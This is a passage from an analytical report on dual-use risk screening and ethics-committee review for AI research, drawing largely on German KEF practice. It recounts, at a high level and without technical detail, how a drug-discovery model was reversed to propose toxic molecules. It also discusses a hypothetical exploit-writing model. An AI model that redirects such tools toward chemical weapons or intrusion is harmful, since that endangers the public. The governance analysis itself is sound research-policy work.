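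The committee focuses mainly on research "of concern". Its definition resembles the American definition of DURC but covers a longer list of things to protect: human dignity, freedom and property as well as life, health and the environment. A tool for identifying dissidents could therefore qualify even if it posed no risk to health.

The document's other twelve questions are for the KEF, but they are also useful to a research team. One is whether the risks are new or could already arise from published work. Others concern the scale of possible damage, the available countermeasures and the harm that *not* doing the research might cause. A team that works through these questions has begun to estimate marginal risk, the risk a project adds to what is already possible.

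The first question is the weak point because it requires researchers to judge whether direct misuse is likely, which is what they would want a KEF's help with. A team that has never thought about misuse will answer "no" in good faith. The form gives such a team little to correct its mistake, because the committee prefers case-by-case judgment and deliberately avoids general criteria and "red lines".

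In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) took a more concrete approach for natural language processing, the field that builds software for handling human language. They first surveyed researchers and practitioners in the field between April and June 2022. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 completed the survey. Of these, 77% considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse, and another 22.7% mainly tried to choose tasks they believed were hard to misuse. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institution's support.

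The sample is too small to give precise figures for the field. Nearly all respondents worked in Europe or North America, and people already interested in misuse were probably more willing to finish the survey, so researchers in general may well be less concerned. The gap between concern and action is still informative because it appears even in a group that is probably more concerned than most researchers.

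The resulting checklist in *Thorny Roses* also has eight questions. The first is whether the researchers have stated the intended use of what they create. The next four are whether anyone could use the work for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them, for example through disinformation. The last three are about prevention: whether the researchers used available resources to limit misuse, whether their institution trained them, and whether its ethics board reviewed and approved the work. Conferences could add the list to their existing forms, and researchers could complete it when planning a project and again before publishing.

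Naming particular harms gives a busy researcher something to react to, but the selection leaves out crime, such as fraud, which respondents had often mentioned. Kaffee and colleagues considered it too broad and believed that the other questions could cover it. This omission is hard to defend for current AI systems, which can write convincing scam messages and help people break into computers. Their definition of dual use also covers only malicious reuse of work that began without harmful intent, so it excludes unintended harms and projects whose main use is already harmful.

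The other difficulty with Kaffee and colleagues' checklist is that it asks only whether a project "can" be misused. Almost any text generator can produce propaganda, just as almost any kitchen knife can injure someone. The Joint Committee's form sets a higher threshold, requiring that misuse be likely, direct and significant, but a team may not be able to judge that.

### Do the seven biological categories fit generative AI?

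Biosecurity reviewers have an option between these two, a list of worrying kinds of experiment. The NSABB's list has seven categories, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote each one for generative AI. The comparison works much better for some categories than for others.

| NSABB category: research that... | Grinbaum and Adomaitis's version for AI | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Makes a biological agent or toxin more harmful | Models enable disinformation and deepfakes and make cyber attacks more effective | Well, where there is an existing attack to compare with |
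| 2. Defeats immunity or a vaccine without medical or agricultural justification | Models outpace watermarks and fact-checking, and insert errors that are hard to spot | Well for work that defeats a particular safeguard, badly for ordinary errors |
| 3. Helps an agent resist treatment or escape detection | Models behave in unpredictable or undetectable ways, and developers release them with too little protection against copying and data extraction | Well for escaping detection, but copying a model is an attack on the model itself |
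| 4. Makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | Models disguise malicious code and generate text faster than people can control | Partly, since mass production resembles spread but disguise belongs under category 3 |
| 5. Changes which hosts an agent can infect | Low costs allow more people to misuse models | Badly, because a wider range of attackers replaces a wider range of victims |
| 6. Makes a host population more susceptible | People depend more on models and trust information less | Well as a description of society, but it doesn't distinguish one project from another |
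| 7. Creates a new agent or revives an extinct one | Models develop unexpected abilities that lead to new kinds of harm or toxic language | Well for a new attack tool, badly for toxic language |

A larger problem with the whole list is that the rewritten categories mostly describe what large language models in general can do, while the NSABB's describe what a particular experiment would do, such as making a vaccine ineffective. A reviewer can sort experiments with the biological list because most experiments in biology do none of the seven things. Under the AI version, a project to improve translation between Danish and Icelandic qualifies about as readily as one that trains a model to write malware, since both involve language models.

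Grinbaum and Adomaitis more or less accept this result, concluding that generative AI research, including work on large language models, can count as DURC. In one place they limit the claim to "powerful" generative AI, but they set no threshold. They don't want to prohibit the research, and they think the label would have symbolic and political value by showing that society takes the technology seriously. It may have that value, but labeling the whole field doesn't help a team decide whether to refer its own project.

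*When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, draws an equally broad conclusion from the social character of science, but uses it to call for changes in how scientists are trained and funded as well as how institutions oversee them. Such a broad claim fits this purpose better, because training can reach every scientist, while a committee can examine only a few projects closely.

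The AI version also omits the exception in the NSABB's second category for work with a clinical or agricultural justification. Security researchers regularly defeat filters and watermarks so that developers can fix them, and without a similar exception the list does not distinguish their work from an attacker's.

Making the categories describe the project again would fix both faults. For category 2, a team could consider whether the project will produce a method that defeats a safeguard now in use, and whether the safeguard's makers will receive the method first. For category 5, a closer equivalent of host range is whether the result would make an existing attack work against new kinds of computer or in new languages. Category 6 is better left to people who study society as a whole. With these changes, the list would exclude most language research but still flag work on automated intrusion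 or undetectable fake accounts.

### Tucker's criteria for risk and governability

All four instruments leave a team with answers but no way to rank them. The arms control expert Jonathan Tucker proposed a graded scheme in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), a book that he edited on emerging biological and chemical technologies. The Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*, a review of the book by Michael Moodie, sets out its criteria. Four concern the risk of misuse:

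- how accessible the technology is
- how easy it is to misuse
- how much harm misuse could cause
- how soon misuse could happen

Five more criteria concern governability, meaning how far laws, professional guidelines and informal measures can control the technology. They are its maturity, the number of scientific disciplines it combines, whether it is mainly hardware or intangible information, how fast it is advancing, and how widely it has spread internationally. The book's contributors rated 14 technologies high, medium or low on these criteria.

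Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak gave top priority to miniature devices for producing chemicals, the only technology they rated high for both risk and governability. Rules had a good chance of preventing a lot of harm there. Five other technologies, including the synthesis of viral genomes, came next, with a mix of high and medium ratings.

Moodie doubts that another equally expert group would have given all the same ratings. He also objects that Tucker presumed that some people would have malign intent. In one of the book's own case studies, a civilian insecticide became a weapon only because a network of people in government and industry worked to turn it into one. This objection is sound for a full estimate of harm, but it matters less at the screening stage, when a team of computer scientists can't investigate terrorists' plans and may as well assume that somebody would try to do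 harm.

Tucker meant the scheme for governments choosing which technologies to regulate, so a research team would have to adapt it. The four risk criteria could help the team decide which of several "yes" answers to address first. The five governability criteria are useful later, if the team plans to release a model. A model that anyone can download would rate low on at least three of them, because it consists of information, spreads internationally within hours and belongs to a fast-moving field. The team should therefore do more to limit the danger before releasing one.

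### The drug-discovery model

Scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, have been unusually candid about a project they began without a screening form. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the company to speak about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Sean Ekins presents the paper that followed in 2022, according to which the team had not previously considered such misuse, even during projects on Ebola and neurotoxins.

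The company had a program that proposed new molecules and marked down those it predicted to be toxic. For the talk, Fabio Urbina, Ekins and their colleagues made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours on the company's server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents that had not been in the training data, and new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the known agents.

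The team only predicted that the molecules were toxic. It made none of them and did not check whether anyone could. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, therefore concludes that the experiment showed how easily people can redirect such a program, but not that the molecules were toxic. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) was less careful. It wrote of 40,000 new possible biochemical weapons and called them "blueprints", but some were not new, and a proposed structure does not include instructions for making a weapon.

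The data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, agrees that the program was easy to reverse but considers a real threat from its output very unlikely. Such models capture only part of how a substance behaves, a usable weapon needs much more than toxicity, and existing agents are lethal enough that an attacker has little reason to look for new ones. These are good reasons to keep the estimate of harm low. Von Csefalvay also thinks that almost everyone in the field already knew such models could be reversed. Yet experienced people at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals hadn't thought of it, which supports using a form that makes researchers consider it.

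The company made two decisions that it could have screened, one to build the program and another to reverse it. None of the four instruments was meant for an American drug company, but their questions are general enough to try on both:

| Instrument | Building the program | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| TU Darmstadt form | No referral | Probably no referral |
| Joint Committee's three questions | Referral only if the team had already thought of misuse | Referral |
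| Kaffee and colleagues' checklist | Possible warning, from the question on military use | Clear warning |
| Grinbaum and Adomaitis's categories | Warning, as for nearly all generative AI | Warning, most clearly under category 7 |

The company would have had good answers to Darmstadt's questions. Its intentions were peaceful both times, and the grants listed in *A teachable moment for dual-use*, a follow-up letter by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), came from the US National Institutes of Health. A cautious respondent might have mentioned that Spiez Laboratory, which had invited the company to speak, belongs to the Swiss defence ministry, but the laboratory's task is protection, so any referral would have been for the wrong reason.

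The question about military use in Kaffee and colleagues' checklist was the most likely to alert the team to possible misuse before it built anything. But the program was then a fairly ordinary medical tool, and referring every such tool to a committee would have overwhelmed it. The right time for a fuller review was at the reversal, when the team set out to find dangerous molecules and anyone who read the Joint Committee's definition would have seen that it might apply.

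The right time to screen the exercise was easy to miss because it differed so little from the company's usual work. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* remarked on its "eerie resemblance" to what the company did day to day. The exercise used the same software, staff and computer, so a form completed when the company first built the program would have given no warning.

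American biosecurity policy offered little help with such cases either. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) observes that policies on DURC typically concentrate on physical laboratory work and do not effectively guide the assessment of computational studies. It also describes the US government's May 2024 policy on such research as rescinded. A synthetic nerve agent could also fall outside the NSABB's original categories, which cover biological agents and toxins, because a toxin in the strict sense is a poison that a living thing produces.

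Spiez Laboratory reviewed and approved the paper before the team submitted it, and the journal's editor and reviewers then removed more detail. This kept the riskiest information from readers, but the molecules already existed on the company's server. Ekins later posed the question the team had skipped, "Should the work even be done?", and recommended weighing benefits and risks before starting.

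### False alarms, missed cases and box-ticking

Dangerous projects are rare, so even a good screening form produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 5 of a university's 1,000 projects are of concern, and that a form catches 4 of them but also wrongly flags one in ten of the rest. The committee then receives about 104 projects, only 4 of which are of concern. If the form wrongly flagged half of the harmless projects, which could easily happen if its questions relied on the word "can", the committee would receive about 500.

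German experience supports the assumption that such cases are rare. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) reports that KEFs, which advise more than 300 institutions, considered at least 124 security-relevant cases between 2016 and 2023. Nine received an outright negative vote. The other 115 were not all false alarms, since a committee can attach conditions to a project, and many cases concerned matters such as export control or military funding. The low total may mean that little dangerous research takes place, or that many teams never recognise it.

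False alarms take up committee time and can also hinder legitimate research. Von Csefalvay fears that frightening headlines will lead to rules that hamper harmless chemistry without stopping a determined attacker. Grinbaum and Adomaitis worry that strict DURC rules would obstruct the open publication of models and most burden less established researchers, who have less help with compliance. But a missed case may lead to irreversible harm, so it would be a mistake to design the screening form to minimize referrals.

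A team can limit both missed harms and unnecessary referrals by separating the search for possible harms from the decision to refer a project. It first goes through a broad list of harms, including crime, and considers each one. It then refers the project only if it can describe a plausible way somebody could misuse the results directly and do serious damage, or if it can't tell. A colleague from another field should take part in the first step, because people who have spent years making a tool useful are badly placed to imagine its abuse.

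Box-ticking is harder to prevent. The NSABB's final recommendations on risky virus research called for "credible" or "plausible" scenarios, and even "highly unlikely but still credible" ones, across fourteen categories of damage. Grinbaum and Adomaitis think this wording suited regulators and lawyers better than working biologists, and that it partly explains why the recommendations had no lasting impact on science. *Thorny Roses* repeats the criticism that checklists can shift responsibility away from the people who create the software, and presents its own list only as a starting point.

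More categories would probably make this worse. It seems better to require one or two written sentences for each serious harm, stating who might misuse the result and why the team considers the danger acceptable. A team can tick a box without thinking, while even a weak sentence gives a colleague or committee something to dispute. Somebody also has to read the answers. A team can honestly answer "no" to each of the last three questions in Kaffee and colleagues' checklist without any consequence unless a conference or university attaches one.

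### Registering the assessment and repeating it

Researchers who pre-register a study record their plans before they have results. Several machine-learning researchers have proposed this to make findings more reliable, and Kaffee and colleagues suggest assessing dual use at the same time. For screening, the team would deposit a dated record of the expected benefits, the misuses it considered, and whether it decided to refer the project, and why.

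One advantage of screening a project before it starts is that the expected benefits are on record, so the team can't invent them later. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount how scientists who reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus added a public health purpose to their 2005 paper in a late revision, which provoked a lively debate. The purpose may have been genuine, but without a record from before the experiment, readers could not tell whether it had guided the work or was added only to defend it.

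A public register would advertise ideas for misuse, so the institution could keep the full record confidential and publish a summary once it is safe. Registration also proves only what a team believed. Before its invitation from Spiez, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals could have registered in good faith that it foresaw no misuse.

The assessment therefore has to be repeatable. Tucker, quoted by Riebe and colleagues, wanted an "iterative process of technology assessment" within research and development. The Joint Committee's questions include whether a KEF should reassess a project at a later stage, when the risks are easier to judge. Kaffee and colleagues' respondents, however, discussed misuse mostly while planning and writing, and less after submission or publication.

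Software teams may revise a project every week, which is too often for a full review each time. Riebe and colleagues note that constant change in fast development cycles makes it harder to build in requirements beyond a program's basic functions, such as ethical ones. A practical compromise is to agree at the start which changes would reopen the assessment, such as a new goal for the system, training data on a hazardous subject, the removal of a safeguard, a new partner, or a decision to let others download the model. At Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, the reversal would have counted as a new goal, so the team would have had to discuss it before starting the six-hour run.

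## Review by an ethics committee

When a research team refers a project to an ethics committee, the committee judges whether the work should go ahead and on what terms. Universities commonly have research ethics committees that review studies before they start, but these mainly protect participants, such as patients in a drug trial. Reviewers of a dual-use project must judge what other people might do with the results, perhaps years later. Germany has a national network of committees for this purpose, called KEFs. Much of the evidence comes from Germany because its science organisations survey these committees regularly.

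### The parallel with medical ethics

Brenneis argues that research ethics committees have a crucial role in judging the dual-use implications of AI, and that they need to tailor their review process to the technology. Brenneis draws a parallel with medical research, where committees have long reviewed projects in advance.

Medicine is an encouraging precedent. Doctors accept that people outside the project will read the plan before the first patient enrols and may demand changes, and AI researchers could get used to this too. The review also comes while changes are still easy to make, which matters if AI is as hard to govern later as Brenneis believes.

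But patients in a trial can read about the dangers, refuse to take part or withdraw, while the victims of a misused model have never heard of the project, so nobody can ask for their consent. Side effects in a trial usually appear while doctors are watching and the committee can still have it stopped, but a fraudster may start using a published model after the research group has broken up. Medical reviewers can often estimate a risk from earlier studies of similar drugs, whereas people who misuse a model choose their methods to get around the precautions.

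An ethics committee that reviews only research on people never sees the many AI projects that have no human participants. When it does review an AI project, it may have to ignore the main danger. Under the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human participants, review boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks. This limit has some merit, since it stops a board from blocking a study because its members dislike the political implications. But a board reviewing an experiment on AI persuasion can therefore protect the volunteers from distress without considering how a propagandist might use the finished chatbot.

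German ethics committees may consider misuse, but their application forms don't always cover it. More than a third of the institutions in the national network rely on a general ethics committee, or one for research on people and animals, that has also taken on dual use. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert found that these committees' application forms still concentrate on the welfare of test subjects. An exception is the informatics department at the University of Hamburg, whose form covers test subjects, data protection, general misuse and military use.

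In 2023 and 2024, the University of Oxford considered whether its ethics review process suited AI research. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a half-day workshop where researchers and committee members generally agreed that the existing principles and structures were a good basis. They wanted faster review, a panel of AI specialists to consult, and periodic checks during projects. Some warned that committees might be too strict with AI because it is new.

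These are sensible improvements to the existing process, but the workshop's scope was narrow. The introductory talk on ethics covered autonomy, privacy, transparency, fairness and environmental impact, but not misuse by outsiders. A committee could adopt all the proposals, and so work faster and with expert advice, and still approve a hazardous model. To address dual use, the tailored review that Brenneis calls for must change what reviewers look for as well as how fast they work.

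### Getting a project to the committee

German institutions mostly leave referral to the researchers. Under the Joint Committee's model statutes, members of a university should seek a KEF's advice before starting research with significant security-relevant risks. This takes few resources and respects academic freedom, but it works only if researchers know that the decision is theirs. In Dreyer's interview *Militärforschung* (2026), Britta Siegmund, the Joint Committee's co-chair, says that responsibility lies with the lead scientists and that many of them are probably unaware of it.

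The Joint Committee has since reworded the weak first question on its 2020 form, where researchers had to say whether their project was *likely* to be security-relevant. In DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, a guide for KEFs from early 2026, they instead say whether they can *rule out* on present knowledge that it is, which a team that has never thought about misuse can't easily claim.

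The new wording will also produce more false alarms, especially in AI, where hardly anyone can rule out misuse of a capable model. A committee that adopts it needs a quick way to screen proposals first. Oxford already does something similar in ordinary ethics review, where the chair and secretariat often handle low-risk projects and the full committee reviews the rest. Workshop participants added that a proposal's use of AI alone shouldn't determine how closely reviewers examine it.

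A funder can also make review a condition of applying for funding. The German research ministry did this in calls for international projects on the bioeconomy and quantum technology. Applicants had to check for a direct *or indirect* risk of significant misuse, weigh any such risk against the benefits, and describe how they would reduce it. If their institution had a KEF, they had to involve it beforehand. A check that includes indirect risk would suit language models well.

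Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, requires every applicant to complete an ethics self-assessment that covers misuse. *Training Bioethics Professionals in AI Ethics* (Aucouturier and Grinbaum, 2025) points out that the EU's scheme lists concerns about AI but gives reviewers no guidance on how to evaluate the answers. Two reviewers may therefore disagree about whether an answer is good enough.

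Stanford University attached its Ethics and Society Review to internal research grants. Applicants describe the risks their work poses to society and how they would reduce them, and a panel from several disciplines responds before the university releases the money. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the process, reported in 2021 on its first 41 proposals. Dual use was among the issues the panel raised most often. In a survey, 58% of the researchers felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

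Those opinions are weak evidence that the research became safer, particularly as they come from people who wanted the grant. The panel's findings are more informative, because it found dual-use problems in proposals that nobody had to refer to it as dangerous. This suggests that a system relying on voluntary referral would miss some of these problems. Stanford could review every proposal because there were few of them. A large university would need to limit review to certain grants or subjects.

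### Choosing the reviewers

About two-thirds of the German institutions have access to a permanent committee. Most of the others have a commissioner, one person who investigates cases on request and consults experts or the institution's leadership when necessary. About 4% convene a committee only when a case arises.

A commissioner can answer quickly and costs little, but may have nobody to correct a mistaken first impression. A permanent committee can build up experience, but only if it gets enough cases. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert warn that institutions often lose their expertise because they have no arrangements for keeping it. Sharing a committee is probably the best solution for a small university, and fifteen Bavarian universities already do this. Larger institutions can add specialists to an existing committee. The University of Mannheim, for example, adds two members with relevant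 expertise for security-relevant cases.

To review an AI project, an ethics committee needs at least two specialists, one who understands what the system could do and one who knows how the harm happens in practice. For a model that finds flaws in software, the second might be someone who has spent years investigating cyberattacks on hospitals. A machine-learning professor may judge the model very well but know little about what slows down a criminal group. An ethicist and a lawyer can help the committee weigh what these specialists report, but they can't make up for missing technical knowledge.

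Aucouturier and Grinbaum argue that committee members who understand AI poorly may overestimate or underestimate ethical problems. They developed a three-hour training session and tried it in France and South Africa. Participants get a short glossary and a checklist with eight chapters, then review invented projects and identify the most serious concerns. One project uses generative AI to predict how viruses mutate and to simulate hypothetical variants, so the leading concern is misuse for biological weapons. Participants found a detailed checklist useful for a subject as technical as AI. It is still unclear whether the training leads to better decisions. Committees will also still need experts, though three hours is enough to teach members when to call one.

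Reviewers also face geopolitical questions. According to the 2026 guide, judging foreign partners or threats to national security often takes knowledge that many KEFs don't have. A new national platform for research security may help. The federal research ministry, the states and the main science organisations agreed on its outline in December 2025, according to the University of Jena's *Establishment of a national platform for research safety*. According to a notice from the Wissenschaftsrat (2026), the council that advises German governments on science policy, the platform has entered its start-up phase and the council will run its service office. Because research security in this context mainly means protection against interference by foreign states, the platform should be more useful to a committee worried about a partner institute than to one worried about fraud.

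### Evidence and weighing

Suppose a university group plans to train a model that finds software flaws and writes programs to exploit them, so that maintainers can see which flaws are urgent. The group wants to let anyone download the model. An ethics committee can't test the model because it doesn't exist yet, but it can ask for the training plan, the results of the closest existing model, a list of the people who will have access, and an account of what an attacker would still need. If the answers are too vague, the committee can approve a small pilot and decide on the full project later.

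Under the 2026 guide, misuse counts as direct if no further substantial steps lie between the result and the harm. To judge this, the committee considers the skills, knowledge, equipment and other resources that misuse would require, and therefore how soon it could happen. By this standard, misuse of a paper describing a new type of security flaw is indirect, because an attacker would still have to write a program to exploit it. The planned model would write that program, which removes one of the steps that made the misuse indirect. The committee should therefore find out which steps the model would take over and how many people can already do them.

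Another question in the guide is what countermeasures would be available after misuse, such as recalling the product or tracing where it went. These are feasible for a model on the university's own server but not for downloaded copies, so the release plan is part of the evidence at this early stage, even though the final decision on release comes much later.

Reviewers then have to weigh the benefits against the risks, but Heinrichs and Ergin Aslan note in *Klausurwoche Dual Use und Missbrauch von Forschungsergebnissen (DUMFE)*, the final report of a German project on dual use, that the risks can't be adequately quantified. The German Ethics Council had proposed following the precautionary principle instead, but Heinrichs and Ergin Aslan add that there was still no procedure for clearly distinguishing misuse from merely unintended use.

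Precaution also gives no clear answer when continuing and stopping the work are both dangerous. According to the guide, abandoning research can block vaccines and other protective measures. Without the flaw-finding model, some flaws would go unfixed for longer, and attackers might find them by other means.

Fixed prohibitions would be more predictable and would spare committees from bargaining with eminent colleagues. The Joint Committee's preference for case-by-case judgment is still reasonable for most AI research, because a prohibition written for today's models might soon cover ordinary software. But this approach leaves each committee to work out its own standards, and a committee that sees one case every few years will have few precedents.

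The committee can weigh benefits and risks more easily if it compares versions of the project instead of only deciding whether to approve it. The group could give maintainers access to the finished model through a server, release the model publicly, or publish only the method. Most of the benefit comes from repairing flaws, and server access would provide much of that benefit with far less risk than a public download. The committee can reach this conclusion without assigning a probability to an attack.

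*Guideline on dual use and misuse of research for committees for ethics* (Heinrichs, Ergin Aslan et al., 2025) likewise sets out decisions and options from which institutions can choose. It came out of the same project, and Brenneis co-wrote it. Heinrichs and Ergin Aslan explain that the participants began with microbiology and weapons of mass destruction, but found this model too narrow once they discussed encryption, psychology and drones. Because the right precautions depend on the research project, they settled on a procedure that any discipline could use. Several universities that were setting up a KEF or its procedures asked for the guideline before it appeared. Reviewers still need technical knowledge from elsewhere, since a procedure for every discipline can't contain much about any one of them.

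### Advice, conditions and vetoes

KEFs only advise, and the lead scientists keep final responsibility. The German constitution protects freedom of research, which only a law can limit, and only to protect other constitutional goods. An advisory role also has a practical advantage, because researchers are more likely to bring a doubtful project to a committee that can't forbid it. Siegmund describes the committees as protection for the scientists who consult them. The weakness is that a researcher who has staked a career on a project can ignore the advice.

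In practice the advice has more force than its legal status suggests. Funders and publishers increasingly require an ethics vote, and the university must decide whether to support the project. Other systems attach the review to something the researcher needs:

| Process | How a project gets there | Attention to misuse by outsiders | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German KEF | Researchers ask for advice, or a funder requires it | Central to its purpose | Advice, often with conditions |
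| Oxford's ethics committees | Researchers apply for ethics approval | Not among the main topics of the AI workshop | Approval |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Researchers apply for certain internal grants | One of the issues raised most often | The university holds back the grant until the review is complete |
| Horizon Europe | Researchers apply for EU funding | Part of the compulsory self-assessment | Part of the funding decision |
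| US board for research on human participants | The study involves people | Excluded where it is a long-range effect of the knowledge gained | Approval |

A university that supplies the money, computers or laboratory for a project has good reason to make the committee's decision binding, because it shares responsibility for what the project produces. A veto over a theoretical paper that a researcher could write at home would be intrusive and hard to enforce.

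A committee should rarely refuse a project outright, since it can usually change the project instead. The guide's suggestions include changing the method, narrowing the scope, choosing staff and partners carefully, securing premises and computers, and delaying or limiting publication. In 2022 and 2023, KEFs asked researchers to resubmit risky results on potentially pandemic pathogens before publishing them. They also advised against creating previously undescribed pathogen variants, and in some cases recommended stricter laboratory safety than the state authority required.

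The group with the flaw-finding model might have to train it on flaws that maintainers have already fixed, run it on computers without an internet connection, and report any new flaw before writing about it. Each condition has drawbacks. A model trained only on old flaws may be less useful, and the guide acknowledges that other scientists can't check results that the authors withhold. DFG and Leopoldina's *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Wissenschaftsverantwortung* (2022), the recommendations the KEFs are based on, treats giving up research as a last resort.

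### Keeping up with a changing project

A single review at the start of a project is poorly suited to AI. Aucouturier and Grinbaum observe that many ethical problems become apparent only during development and use. They want committees to include AI ethics specialists who stay in touch with the team and follow up on recommendations. In another model, an ethics adviser works inside the project from planning to implementation. An adviser who works with the team every week will notice changes that a committee would miss, but may also come to share the team's enthusiasm.

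The workload is a serious obstacle. KEFs take between one week and three months to deal with an enquiry, so a team that revises its model every month could produce three new versions while waiting for the slowest reply. The committee could name one member with technical knowledge to approve small changes and refer back only changes that reopen the assessment. That person should also check whether the researchers have met the committee's conditions, because requiring them to keep a model offline achieves little if nobody verifies that they do.

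Aucouturier and Grinbaum also warn that continuous oversight without extra staff could overburden committees and lower the quality of their reviews. They favour matching the strictness of the review to the risk. Most language research would then get no follow-up, which would leave committees time for the few projects that need it.

### Germany's 124 cases

By September 2024, Germany had at least 122 KEFs or similar bodies. Four surveys found 124 cases from 2016 to 2023, or about one per committee in eight years, although some committees are younger than that. The Joint Committee issued a further report in 2026, announced in DFG's *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* (2026).

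The total is low partly because many institutions didn't answer. In the latest survey, covering 2022 and 2023, 72 of the 142 contact persons replied, and their institutions had 59 of the 122 KEFs. They reported at least 30 projects, all from only 11 committees. If the other KEFs reviewed projects at the same rate, the true number would be about 62 for the two years. It could be lower, since people with nothing to report have less reason to complete a survey, or higher if some committees didn't report confidential cases.

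A strict definition also keeps the number down. Siegmund says that anyone with enough imagination can find security risks everywhere, but that few remain once the harm has to be direct and significant. On this view, the low total means the system is working as intended.

The other explanation is that researchers don't know the committees exist. On average, the contact persons estimated the visibility of their KEF at below 50 per cent, and a quarter of them put it below 30 per cent. These are guesses by people close to the committees, who may well overestimate how many colleagues have heard of them. Only half of the contact persons reported that their institution had information about the subject on a website, and only 14 of the 72 knew of any teaching on it.

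The figures don't show which explanation matters more, because they cover only referred projects. A university could find out by having a KEF review a random sample of unreferred projects. If the KEF examined 600 and found none of concern, the university could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 200 unreferred projects were of concern. Reading 600 short summaries would be a lot of work for one committee but manageable for a national survey.

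The record contains even less information about AI. It lists no subject for half of the 30 projects. Of the rest, seven were in biology, six in engineering and only two in computer science. At least seven of the 30 passed without conditions and eleven with conditions, while the committees advised against two entirely. They advised against an energy research project because they considered it an arms cooperation, and against the other because the Chinese partners were known to work with the Chinese military. A KEF also partly advised against work on simulation software because of a company with close military ties.

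The two rejections thus concerned dual use in the civilian-military sense, and the purpose or partners mattered more than what a criminal could do with the results. The committees can address wider misuse, as they did in some biology projects, but the survey gives almost no evidence of how well they would judge a model that helps people commit fraud or break into computers.

KEFs may shift further towards military questions because the German government and the EU want more research that serves both civilian and defence purposes. HRK (2026), a resolution of the German Rectors' Conference, supports the view that "dual use" is losing its analytical precision, since nearly all research could have both civilian and security or defence applications. This is a good reason for KEFs to concentrate on serious harm. If they have to examine every project with a possible military customer, they will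 have less time for the few whose results would be dangerous no matter who used them.

### Self-regulation and outside control

The German system began as an alternative to legislation. Siegmund recalls that after the bird flu experiments of 2012, Germany debated for a long time whether to regulate such research by law. Scientists argued that they should regulate themselves, and the Joint Committee was established in 2015.

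DFG and Leopoldina's recommendations justify this arrangement on the grounds that scientists are close to the subject, can warn of new problems early, and can respond faster and more flexibly than a legislature. This is persuasive for AI, because a parliament drafting a law about last year's models would probably finish after researchers had moved on, whereas a KEF can sometimes answer within a week.

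The bioethicist Michael Selgelid has doubted whether scientists are equipped to judge the risks of publishing their research. They seldom have training in security, and governments keep some of the relevant facts secret. The danger of publishing the mousepox experiment, for instance, depends partly on who might still hold smallpox virus, which an ordinary virologist cannot find out. Scientists also benefit from publishing, so even honest ones have a reason to see the risk as small.

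The German evidence supports parts of both positions. The committees impose conditions that the law doesn't require, which counts against the suspicion that colleagues simply approve each other's work. But they lack security expertise, according to their own guide, and after nearly a decade many researchers apparently still hadn't heard of them. It would make sense to leave the technical judgment to scientists, add people with security knowledge, and let a funder or university decide which projects the committees must review. A few extreme cases might also need a government's decision, since only a government can know the secret information about the threat.

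Under the May 2024 US policy on dangerous biological research, researchers would identify projects in the listed categories, a review body at their institution would examine them, and the federal funding agency would decide whether to fund them and on what conditions. In May 2025, one day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes pathogens more harmful, and ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Government control is therefore vulnerable to a change of administration, which can overturn the rules just as universities have prepared for them, although a local committee can continue its work in the meantime.

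### Laboratories without public money

Nearly all these arrangements depend on public funding or on a university. A ministry can require a KEF's involvement because it pays for the project, and Stanford can hold back its own grant. A company that pays for its own research can skip the review without breaking a funding condition. This is a large gap in AI, where companies build the most capable models. Some laws now place duties directly on model providers, however they are funded.

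DFG and Leopoldina wrote their recommendations primarily for publicly funded research. They say that the principles of personal responsibility and risk analysis also apply to scientists in industry, but that employment law modifies the advice on conducting research and involving ethics committees. A professor can take a worrying plan to the university's KEF, whereas an employee who showed a company's unreleased model to an outside committee might be breaching a contract. The American order of May 2025 addressed the same gap in biology by calling for a strategy to cover dangerous research that receives no federal funding.

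Some companies have set up their own review bodies. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards for a powerful model are sufficient and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the leadership's decisions. Unlike a university committee, such a group can see test results from the unreleased model, talk to the engineers the same day and return to the question whenever the model changes.

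An AI company's internal reviewers also judge their own employer's product. A KEF's members may be reluctant to obstruct a colleague, but their salaries don't depend on the project. An internal reviewer may have to recommend delaying a model on which the year's revenue depends, and that recommendation goes to the people who planned the launch.

Outside members can help, but only if the company listens to them. In 2022, an ethics board of outside experts advised Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns, against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, the company announced that it was developing such drones to protect schools. Nine board members resigned in protest, and Axon paused the project. The board's private advice had not stopped the project, but its members were free to object in public. A company that wants credible review could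 agree in advance to let outside reviewers publish their conclusions once they have removed any details that would help an attacker.

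## Testing what the model can do

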